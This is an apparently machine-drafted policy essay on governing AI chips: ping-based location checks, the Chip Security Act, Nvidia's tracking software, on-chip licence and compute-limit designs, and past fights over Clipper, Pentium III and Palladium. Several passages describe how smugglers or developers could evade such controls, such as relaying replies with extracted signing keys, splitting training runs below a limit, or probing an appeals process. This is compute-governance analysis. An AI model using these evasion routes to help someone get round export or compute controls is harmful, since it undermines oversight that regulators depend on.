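A determined smuggler can weaken the limit. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of microwave links could be up to 1,500 km away and still answer in 10 milliseconds. A smuggler who extracted the chip's signing key could do better by leaving a small computer in Malaysia to answer while the chip worked in China. The verifier could also introduce an error by subtracting too much time for the chip to sign. If it allowed 5 milliseconds and signing took only 1, the chip could be 400 km further away than calculated.

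### How placement and frequency change what is learned

Adding servers narrows the area. Suppose two servers 1,200 km apart each get a reply in 7 milliseconds. The chip must be within 700 km of both. A circle with that radius covers about 1.5 million km², but the circles around the two servers overlap only in a strip 200 km across at its widest, covering just under 100,000 km². More servers around the strip would shrink it further, until the delays in local networks were larger than the differences in travel time due to distance.

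Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers more than four times the area of Singapore and could contain dozens of data centres, though in a remote area it might contain only one. This imprecision therefore gives the least protection to secret data centres in remote places, such as one a defence ministry has put in a desert.

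More frequent checks also make the location more precise, because the fastest reply limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip's replies take between 6 and 10 milliseconds, a single check might place it within 1,000 km, but the fastest of a thousand would place it within 600 km. Hourly checks on a whole building would also reveal when the operator installed a new batch of chips and when the building lost its connection. For 100,000 chips, hourly checks would create 876 million records a year, compared with 1.2 million for monthly checks. But with monthly checks, a smuggler would have up to a month to move a chip before anyone noticed.

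Location checks will seldom show that a smuggled chip is in China, because its new owner will probably disconnect it. The verifier will then see only that the chip has stopped replying, as it would if the chip were broken, in storage or behind a faulty network connection. A missing reply can justify questioning the owner or sending an inspector, but it is poor evidence for a penalty.

Besides a chip's distance, the verifier learns the network address its reply came from, which may identify the company that runs the internet connection. Checking whether a chip has moved also requires a list of where every chip is supposed to be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining delay-based checks with a central chip registry, an idea Sastry and colleagues also discussed. The registry would record how many chips each company has at each site, which the checks can't reveal.

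A scheme could avoid collecting most of this. For a chip in Kuala Lumpur, the server could test whether the reply arrived within 19 milliseconds, record only whether it did, and delete the exact time. The seller could keep the address and give it to the regulator only if the chip failed repeatedly.

### What CSET found

In *Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five ways to check where chips are: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and electronic location. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. By this standard, a government can't rely on company statements or inventory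 software to catch smugglers, though these may be the least intrusive options.

The researchers then compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Outside estimates also suggest pings would be cheap. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers think updating the chips' software might cost less than $1 million. They think the system would also need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The update could also be quick, since researchers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

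Feldgoise expects cheap location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but considers it unknowable how much smuggling they would deter. The checks also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, the chips would pass every location check because they would never move. CSET therefore treats inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. It recommends that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

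### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and other representatives sponsored a House version. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification. Exporters would also have to tell the department if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with its security. The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation.

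The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Under the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the department would have a year instead of 180 days to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware (the low-level software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure. The options include periodic on-site audits, company statements and pings. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so owners might have time to hide a diversion before each audit.

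This flexibility makes the bill hard to judge on privacy grounds. The department could satisfy it with a yearly inventory or with hourly pings from several servers, and these differ greatly in what they reveal. The rule the department wrote afterwards would determine whether the law uses the least intrusive method that works.

In July lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. House and Senate leaders later agreed. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. But as of 4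 December the leaders had not released the final text, and its terms on methods and data could still differ from the committee's.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips concerned, has moved from resisting location checks to requiring them of some customers. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that helps customers see where their GPUs are, monitor their condition and check cryptographically that nobody has altered them. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate, the company said that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use it. Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the number that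 smugglers may have taken to China in two years.

Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, which chips it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse. Voltgrid News adds that the signed reports work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, even though researchers got pings to work on the older H100.

Fleet Intelligence raises a different privacy problem from a simple ping. It judges location from server telemetry as well as communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and customers also use it to monitor the health of their machines. Nvidia advised Chaudhuri and colleagues to disable telemetry for sensitive work. A neocloud that hosts such work should be able to prove where its chips are without switching telemetry back on.

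Nvidia seems to have viewed the Chip Security Act more favourably in private than its industry did in public. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm the account. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has a reason to stress its feasibility, but his account is easy to believe now that Nvidia is imposing its own tracking tool. The account doesn't show whether the checks would withstand a well-funded smuggler.

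### Who holds the data, and what might be added

Supporters of the bill say it would not create government surveillance. In *The Chip Security Act*, the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would receive the location data and would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A ping would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles and reveal nothing about the model it was running. Data centres with no internet connection could instead use audits or rely on certification by an American company that controls the chips. The group also says operators already record each GPU's power draw and temperature, which it considers more invasive.

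The comparison with telemetry is fair about what is measured, but an operator that records its own chips' temperature isn't sharing that information with anyone else. Leaving the data with the company also gives only limited protection from government access. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that records from Fleet Intelligence are already used in the Bureau of Industry and Security's audits. Nvidia hasn't said whether the bureau could get them in other ways. Customers abroad may not find it very reassuring that an American company holds the data instead of the American government.

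The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes the bill, is more worried about hackers. Manufacturers sell the same chips to American and allied customers, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location software might learn where government and military systems are, or disable them. The group cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the following year, and it was never widely adopted.

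The Action Fund replies that Clipper gave access to the content of messages, whereas a ping needs only a software update and can't read anything. This is a better reply to the comparison with Clipper than to the worry behind it, because software that responds to outside signals can have flaws whatever its purpose. A flaw in code installed on every exported chip would affect many customers at once. The risk is smaller if the new function uses the chip's existing attestation system, if outsiders can inspect the code, and if the location check can't issue commands to the rest of the chip.

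Critics also fear that location checks would lead to stronger controls. Under the 2025 bill, the government would have to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to slow or disable smuggled chips. The Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause limits the Commerce Department, but a later Congress could repeal it.

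Monitoring could also expand without a kill switch, because location alone reveals little about how a chip is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. To tell these apart, an official has to ask who is renting the chip. Nvidia has reportedly begun asking already. Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the company makes neoclouds hand over a list of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any GPUs. Nvidia declined to comment. If it does hold those lists, it could combine them with its location records to work out which companies are renting chips, roughly where and on what scale.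 The bill's assurance that the data stays with companies would not prevent this.

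## Enforcing limits on the chip instead of reporting use

On-chip enforcement means building limits into chips so that they block forbidden jobs. An iPhone does something similar when it blocks an unauthorised app. With such limits, regulators could do without many records of compute use. They wouldn't need a log of a company's training runs, for example, if its chips couldn't carry out one above the legal limit. The drawback is that someone other than the owner decides what the hardware may do.

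### The main designs

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early proposal from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a valid operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS argues that the scheme needs no secret monitoring or back doors. A regulator could decline to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, or of an owner who refused a legally required check.

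Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor that could check the computing job as well as the licence. It would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure, so all data and instructions would pass through it. It could therefore count the operations in a training run and stop the run at a limit. They call the system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, because authorised parties could update its rules.

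The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) spreads the licence check across thousands of tiny circuits on each chip. Each circuit controls something small but essential, such as routing data, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Each circuit's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the allowance, every operation lowers it, and the circuit stops working at zero. Petrie has the allowance run out instead of relying on a "stop" signal because an owner could shield the chip from the signal but couldn't forge a licence.

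Another option is to limit how many chips can work together, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses for cases where the risks warrant it. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each guarantee processor encrypts its chip's outgoing data and gives the key only to approved recipients. A regulator could let a group of 256 H100s run anything, because they would take about 31 years to reach 10^26 operations. How private this is depends on who approves the recipients. Every group has to report its configuration if an outside authority does it, but no information has to leave the site if each processor checks a table stored there.

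### One rule, from drafting to refusal

Suppose several governments want chips to block any training run above 10^26 operations. The table shows step by step how a flexHEG system with expiring licences would apply that rule.

| Step | What happens | What leaves the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Engineers turn the limit into code that counts operations | Nothing |
| Signing | The required number of governments sign the code | Nothing |
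| Installation | The owner loads the update, and the guarantee processor checks the signatures | Nothing |
| Licensing | The chip requests a licence, which states the oldest version of the rules it may run | New random numbers, about 10 kilobytes in Petrie's design |
| Local checking | Each processor counts its own chip's operations and adds those of chips that sent it data | Operation counts, to other chips in the cluster, and hashes of outside data if an auditor must vouch for it |
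| Refusal | The processor blocks the operation that would exceed the limit | Nothing, though the owner sees the job stop |

If a run stays below the limit, the regulator learns neither its size nor its dates, which is less than it would learn even from a report with rounded figures.

The local check has to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first chip added the second's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each chip log every chip's operations separately. They estimate that a log covering a million sources would take only about 30 megabytes.

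A developer could also cheat by stopping just below the limit and feeding the half-trained model back in as "new data". An auditor could guard against this by inspecting outside data and vouching for its hash, but the auditor would then see the hospital's scans. Another remedy is to accept large amounts of data only if someone registered the hash at least three months earlier. Reaching 10^27 operations would then take ten stages, with more than two years of waiting in total. The delay is much better for privacy than the inspection, but the hospital couldn't train a model on last week's scans.

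Licence requests also reveal that a chip is in use, and their frequency could hint at how hard it is working. In a variant of Petrie's design that doesn't use random numbers, each request contains a permanent identifier, so the authority could recognise the same chip every time. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences over a one-way link. The chip couldn't send out a random number over such a link, so it would need a reliable clock to reject old licences.

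The researcher David Dalrymple originally proposed an even more private design, in which chips would report nothing and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect whether someone looking for a software flaw intends to fix it or exploit it. Nobody could be sure that a new enclosure was impossible to break, so inspectors would still have to visit and would need a register of owners and locations. CNAS also expects on-chip enforcement to require ownership tracking and some inspections. On-chip enforcement can therefore replace many records of what chips are doing, but authorities would still need to know who has them.

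### Less surveillance, more remote control

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a licence required for general use is effectively a remote off switch. A foreign government that controlled the licences could shut down a French hospital's chips just by not renewing the hospital's licence, without learning anything about its patients.

Chips could also stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, and a network failure could stop them once their current licences ran out. Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places, making licences last for days, and using satellite links or couriers if the network fails.

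Whoever signs the chip's rules can tighten them later. A limit of 10^26 operations affects a few companies, but an update could lower it to 10^23, which a university laboratory could reach. Petrie suggests that future licences might permit only particular model weights or approved workloads. A regulator could use such licences to block a dangerous model, but a government could also use them to block a model that reconstructs censored posts, without learning who was using it. The same circuits could also keep a signed log of the work they had allowed, which would bring back the surveillance that on-chip enforcement was meant to avoid.

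Licences for individual chips are easier to abuse than general rules because officials can single out one company. But general rules can also be unfair. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a group of states could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by a rival.

### Safeguards against a government that can compel the signers

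Requiring several signatures helps only if no single government can compel enough of the signers. Five companies in California would offer little protection against the US government. The number of signatures also matters in two opposite ways, because a rule that is hard to change may be easy to let lapse. With five signers, the possibilities include:

| Signatures needed to change a rule | Signatures needed to renew it | Signers a government must control to impose a new rule | Signers it must control to switch chips off |
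|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver, probably a major state or bloc, must sign a new rule, but a fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old one. Letting any one approver extend it would give the best protection against a shutdown, but a state could then agree to a stricter rule in public while secretly extending the looser one for its own chips. A government that gained control of enough signers could also entrench itself, because an update can change who signs future updates.

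Fixing the rules at sale protects owners of existing chips much better, because compelling the signers achieves nothing if a chip's rules are permanent and its licence never expires. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", which only lets rules become looser, and a permanent minimum that they compare to a bill of rights. The minimum would let small clusters run any computation, so the hospital could keep working whatever the signers did. However, nobody could force owners to install a security fix, and nobody could lower the limit when better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous. The government could also demand different rules for the next generation of chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that old chips stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after their successors launch, so the protection would last a fairly short time for a frontier developer.

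Public code makes abuse easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. Researchers could read a proposed update and warn owners that it would send reports to a government. They would still have to trust that the manufacturer had built the chip to the published design. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) identifies this assumption in today's secure hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips to check that they match the design. They also note that a classifier trying to recognise forbidden jobs by their general pattern is harder to fool if its workings stay secret. This conflicts with publishing the code, though a rule that only counts operations is easier to publish.

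Another safeguard is to let owners refuse updates. Writing about security hardware for personal computers, EFF (2003) argued that the owner's wishes should always override those of software suppliers. Under that principle, a government that had compelled every signer would still need the owner's agreement to install an update. But the right to refuse means little if the chip loses its licence without the update. It also doesn't protect the hospital or the student if they rent their chips, because the cloud company is the owner.

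Petrie and colleagues propose a compromise called a binding commitment, in which an owner voluntarily accepts a rule for a fixed period, cannot cancel it early, and can prove to others that it applies. They think the best way to keep to the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is to use chips for verification, and perhaps for these commitments, without forced updates. This seems best for owners who want to show that they are complying. It won't stop smugglers, who have no reason to volunteer. A government determined to stop them will want expiring licences, and should then have to share the power to withhold renewal with governments it can't control.

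### What engineers have built so far

Some of the technology needed to enforce limits on the chip is already in use. CNAS reports that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the necessary features, and that some commercial hardware requires operating licences. Many devices run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record its operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they were designed for debugging and offer weak protection against a determined owner. IBM and Private Machines sell small security processors in enclosures that react to tampering. Adapting these enclosures to AI chips is difficult because one chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat.

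Other parts have reached only early testing. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but this is far from a device that can judge and stop a large training run. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to slow a chip down instead of stopping it. In a simulation of an Nvidia A100, cutting individual memory resources to as little as an eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80%.

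Petrie's off-switch circuits have not been built, nor have flexHEG's limits on linked chips or its automatic checks across thousands of chips. Permanent restrictions on future rules are further off, because engineers would first have to define an abusive rule precisely enough for a chip to detect it. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies could develop adequate security in 18 months to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of four more years for the chips to become widespread. Developing and spreading them would require help from companies such as Nvidia, which has publicly refused to build off switches. A government that wants to learn about large training runs soon will have to rely on reports.

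### Appealing without revealing the job

A false refusal that stopped 29,000 chips for a day would cost a developer about $3.9 million in computing, at $5.60 per chip-hour. Such mistakes should be rare under rules that count operations, but could be common under rules meant to recognise a type of training. The developer may be reluctant to hand over its code to prove that the refusal was a mistake.

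Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead create a small, harmless job that triggers the same refusal. The rule's maintainers could study it and correct the fault without seeing the real job. If the developer couldn't reproduce the problem, an AI model running on secure hardware at the site could examine the full records and release only its verdict. Petrie and colleagues describe a less private option, in which an official reads the records in a controlled room under the developer's supervision and takes nothing away.

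An appeals body could then sign a permit for the hash of that job, so the work could resume before engineers had fixed the rule for everyone. The body should be independent of whoever wrote the rule. It should also have a short deadline, because a developer with thousands of idle chips will otherwise feel pressure to give up its secrets. Finally, it should limit how many test jobs each developer can submit. A dishonest developer could otherwise keep submitting harmless examples until it learned how to disguise a forbidden job.

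## Anticipating public rejection of hardware identifiers

Location checks and on-chip limits can work only if people buy the chips that contain them. Since 1993, customers and campaigners have fought several identifiers and controls built into phones and computers, and tolerated others. Those disputes are the best available guide to how buyers might react to monitored AI chips, though few people measured public opinion at the time.

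### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted phone calls well enough to defeat wiretaps. According to a government paper published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 1993), a privacy group, AT&T was expected to have made 10,000 of them by the following April. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed Clipper, a chip that encrypted calls but left the government a way to decrypt them. The government persuaded AT&T to use the chip, partly by promising to buy a significant number of the new phones.

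Under this system, known as key escrow, the government kept a copy of every chip's key. A wiretap would have worked in four steps:

1. Before a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number (32 bits), an encrypted copy of the key for that call (80 bits) and a checksum for detecting errors (16 bits).
2. Police who recorded the call opened the field with a key common to all the devices and read the serial number.
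3. They gave the serial number to two agencies, each of which held a share of that chip's own key. EPIC names them as NIST and the Treasury.
4. The police combined the shares, recovered the key for the call and decrypted it.

Cryptographers asked why criminals would use a Clipper phone when the government had announced it could tap it, and who would protect the stored keys from thieves. They also distrusted the cipher, which the NSA had designed in secret. EPIC and EFF called the scheme illegal and ineffective, according to Crypto Museum. In March 1994, a month after the White House adopted Clipper, 80% of the 1,000 Americans in a Time/CNN poll opposed it after pollsters told them about it.

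Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that spring. The field's 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until the receiving chip accepted one. The call would then go through, still encrypted, but the field would be useless to police trying to wiretap it. The flaw didn't let strangers listen to calls.

AT&T's phone was the only full product to use the Clipper chip. *Clipper Chip*, a university wiki page from Hochschule Campus Wien, puts production at a few thousand, all for US government agencies. EFF considers the proposal to have been dead by 1996, although the government promoted similar schemes until the end of the decade.

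Public anger was only one cause of Clipper's failure. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, because the store of keys was such an attractive target and because Clipper needed special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a review of the policy's failure, lists explanations from earlier research, including court challenges, disagreement in Washington and industry's fear of losing growth abroad. It finds that this research did little to establish how much each mattered.

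### The Pentium III serial number

Intel gave every Pentium III processor, launched in early 1999, a unique number. The company said the number would improve security and help firms keep track of their computers. The blog post *Pentium III launched Feb 28, 1999* explains that software could read the number with a single instruction unless someone had disabled it in the computer's start-up settings. Privacy groups feared that websites would use the number to recognise people wherever they went online.

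EPIC and another campaign group, Junkbusters, called a boycott of Intel before the chip went on sale. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that Intel then agreed to turn the number off by default. The groups continued the boycott because software companies and online shops could still make customers turn the number back on. The European Parliament considered measures to keep the chips out of Europeans' computers.

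The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) contradicts Computable, reporting that Intel launched the number switched on by default despite vigorous lobbying inside the company. Both accounts could be right if the chip started with the number on and software then turned it off.

In May 2000 Intel confirmed that its next processor would not have the processor serial number. A spokesman denied that privacy groups had forced the change, but admitted to "an element of negativity" around the number. Hardly anyone had found a use for the number. Microsoft told The Register that it had never used it and knew of no software company that had. Intel suggested several replacements, including the addresses built into network cards, which are also unique hardware numbers. Nobody seems to have shown that the boycott reduced Intel's sales.

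### Palladium and the Management Engine

Intel also pointed to the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group that was designing a security chip for PCs. The chip would record which software a computer had started and could report that record to others, an early form of attestation. In June 2002 Microsoft revealed Palladium, a plan to build Windows features on such hardware. Programs would run in a sealed compartment that other software couldn't read, and a company could remotely check what the PC was running before sending it anything.

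Critics such as Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, and Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, argued that Microsoft's Palladium would transfer control of a PC from its owner to software companies and film studios. A studio could refuse to send a film to a computer running software it disliked. Microsoft replied that Palladium would be off by default. The critics answered, as Intel's boycotters had, that owners would have to turn it on to get what they needed, such as a film.

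Microsoft renamed the project in 2003 and then cut it back, partly because software companies didn't want to rewrite their programs for it. The main part to reach customers in Windows Vista in 2007 was disk encryption that could use the security chip. This protected a laptop owner's data from thieves but gave film studios no new power.

Intel has kept its Management Engine in its chips despite much stronger criticism. The engine is a small processor that runs its own closed software alongside the main processor, even while the PC is asleep. Companies can use it to repair employees' computers remotely. In May 2017 Intel disclosed a flaw that let attackers take control of some business PCs without a password. EFF demanded a way for owners to disable the engine. Later that year, researchers at the security firm Positive Technologies found a hidden setting that turned most of it off. Intel said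 it had added the setting for a US government programme. A few small PC makers began selling laptops with the engine disabled, but unhappy customers had few other options, since AMD's processors contained something similar.

### Identifiers that people live with

Every mobile phone has a serial number, called an IMEI, which it reports to the network. Owners can't switch it off, and Britain made changing one a crime in 2002. Police can use the number to track a phone, but networks can also use it to block a stolen one. There has never been a large boycott of phones over these numbers.

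The PC security chip that worried Palladium's critics is now ordinary too. Microsoft has required one for Windows 11 since 2021, and many of the complaints were about older computers that couldn't upgrade. The chip protects the keys to an encrypted disk, so a thief can't read the files on a stolen laptop. The critics were partly right, though, because some online games won't start on a Windows 11 PC unless the chip is on.

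None of this shows that people have consented. Most have never heard of an IMEI, and anyone who needs a phone can't buy one without it.

### China and the H20

The first big dispute over tracking AI chips concerned the H20, a less powerful processor that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration banned its sale in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cites American lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025)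 interprets the mention of lawmakers' calls as a reference to the Chip Security Act. The regulator published no technical evidence against the H20.

Nvidia denied the allegation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which compares a chip with an off switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company also cited Clipper, saying the chip's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the system. This only loosely describes Blaze's discovery, which helped users avoid the back door, but the cryptographers' worry about stolen keys does support Nvidia's case.

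The denial didn't satisfy Beijing. The *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs", and another state media account claimed the chips could be shut down remotely through a hardware back door, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*. By mid-August, authorities had discouraged a range of firms from using the H20, especially for government work, as Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports. In September, the regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

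Fear of back doors may not have been the main reason. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security complaint is a convenient way to encourage that. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41%. American export controls were reducing Nvidia's sales throughout that period, so the figures can't show how many buyers left because they distrusted the hardware.

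Many Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents. Reuters found $3.2 billion of Chinese projects and equipment deals tied to restricted Nvidia processors, though some were only planned. The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments, which suggests that the warnings of 2025 didn't deter every buyer.

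Nvidia's position has changed since its denial. In August 2025 it defended optional software that customers control. Its location software, Fleet Intelligence, fitted that description at first, because customers installed it themselves and any location check was opt-in, as Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports. Nvidia has since decided to make it compulsory for overseas neoclouds. The software still cannot switch chips off, as *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also points out. But buyers who relied on the word "optional" in 2025 have a fair complaint.

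Beijing doesn't seem to have responded officially to the new requirement. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in November 2026 over a different policy, American limits on remote access to chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*.

### What separates the failures from the survivors

| Feature | Default | Benefit to the user | Who holds the key or reads the number | Open to inspection | Rivals without it | Outcome |
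|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | On | Private calls, except from the government | Two US agencies | No, secret cipher | Free encryption software | Abandoned |
| Pentium III number | Disputed | Very little | Any program on the PC | Partly | AMD's chips | Dropped after one generation |
| Palladium | Off, as planned | Protection from malicious software | The PC's security chip | Microsoft promised to publish the core code | Older Windows, Linux | Cut back |
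| Management Engine | On | Remote repairs, mainly for companies | Intel signs the software | No | Very few | Still in use |
| Phone serial number | On | Blocking of stolen phones | Phone networks | Published standard | None | Tolerated |
| PC security chip | Often off at first, now usually on | Disk encryption | The chip itself | Published standard | Few | Accepted |
| Nvidia's location software | Opt-in, soon compulsory for some | Fleet monitoring, perhaps easier access to chips | Nvidia can verify the reports | Open-source version | Huawei's weaker chips | Too early to tell |

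Neither default settings nor secrecy consistently explains which hardware the public rejected. Palladium met public opposition despite its privacy-friendly default, while people accept phones that report their serial numbers without permission. Secrecy hurt Clipper, but the Management Engine is still in use despite its own secrecy. The clearest difference is that Clipper and the Pentium III serial number offered users little they couldn't get elsewhere, while phone buyers had no alternative and the PC security chip did something useful. Seven cases, most of them famous because people fought over them, are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that designers shouldn't expect an off-by-default setting to be enough to prevent public rejection.

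### When the buyer is a company or a state

A company ordering 20,000 chips, unlike most people buying a PC, can employ engineers to inspect the software and lawyers to limit what the seller may collect, and it probably monitors its own machines already. Its main concern is likely whether it can get the chips at all. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Nvidia's software if that helped its customers get approval. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a claim that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Agreement on these terms is weak evidence that buyers trust the software.

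Governments are harder to satisfy than consumers. Intel's boycotters had to persuade customers one at a time, whereas China's regulator could tell the country's largest technology companies to cancel their orders within a week. A defence ministry also has more to fear than a shopper, because a hidden off switch could disable its computers during a war. Clipper is therefore a better guide than the Pentium III to how foreign governments will react. They had good reason to avoid a phone whose keys the US government held, and they have a similar reason to avoid a chip that needs a US government licence.

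Transformer notes that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind in quality and scale, so foreign buyers who object to tracking in American chips have few alternatives for now. Opponents of tracking warn that it could drive these buyers to Huawei. If Chinese chips improve, refusing American ones will become easier, and buyers who accept tracking today may reconsider.

People whose data is processed on the chips have no say in which chips are bought. A hospital patient can't boycott a GPU in a cloud company's data centre, so a lack of public protest would be weak evidence that patients approve of hardware identifiers. Patients have to rely on the hardware's design and the law for protection.

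There appear to be no published surveys of whether data-centre buyers would refuse tracked chips, and no sales figures that isolate the effect of tracking. Nvidia's new requirement won't easily provide such figures, because in the same month the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A fall in orders from those countries could be due to either requirement.

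Before making location checks compulsory, a government could test whether buyers would accept them. It could offer faster export licences to those who do, publish the code and exactly what the checks record, and count how many buyers take the offer. It should also ask those who decline what they object to. A buyer who fears an off switch might accept a chip that outsiders have examined and found to have none, but one who doesn't want the American government to know where its data centres are would need a different design.

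## Inspecting data centres abroad without exposing secrets

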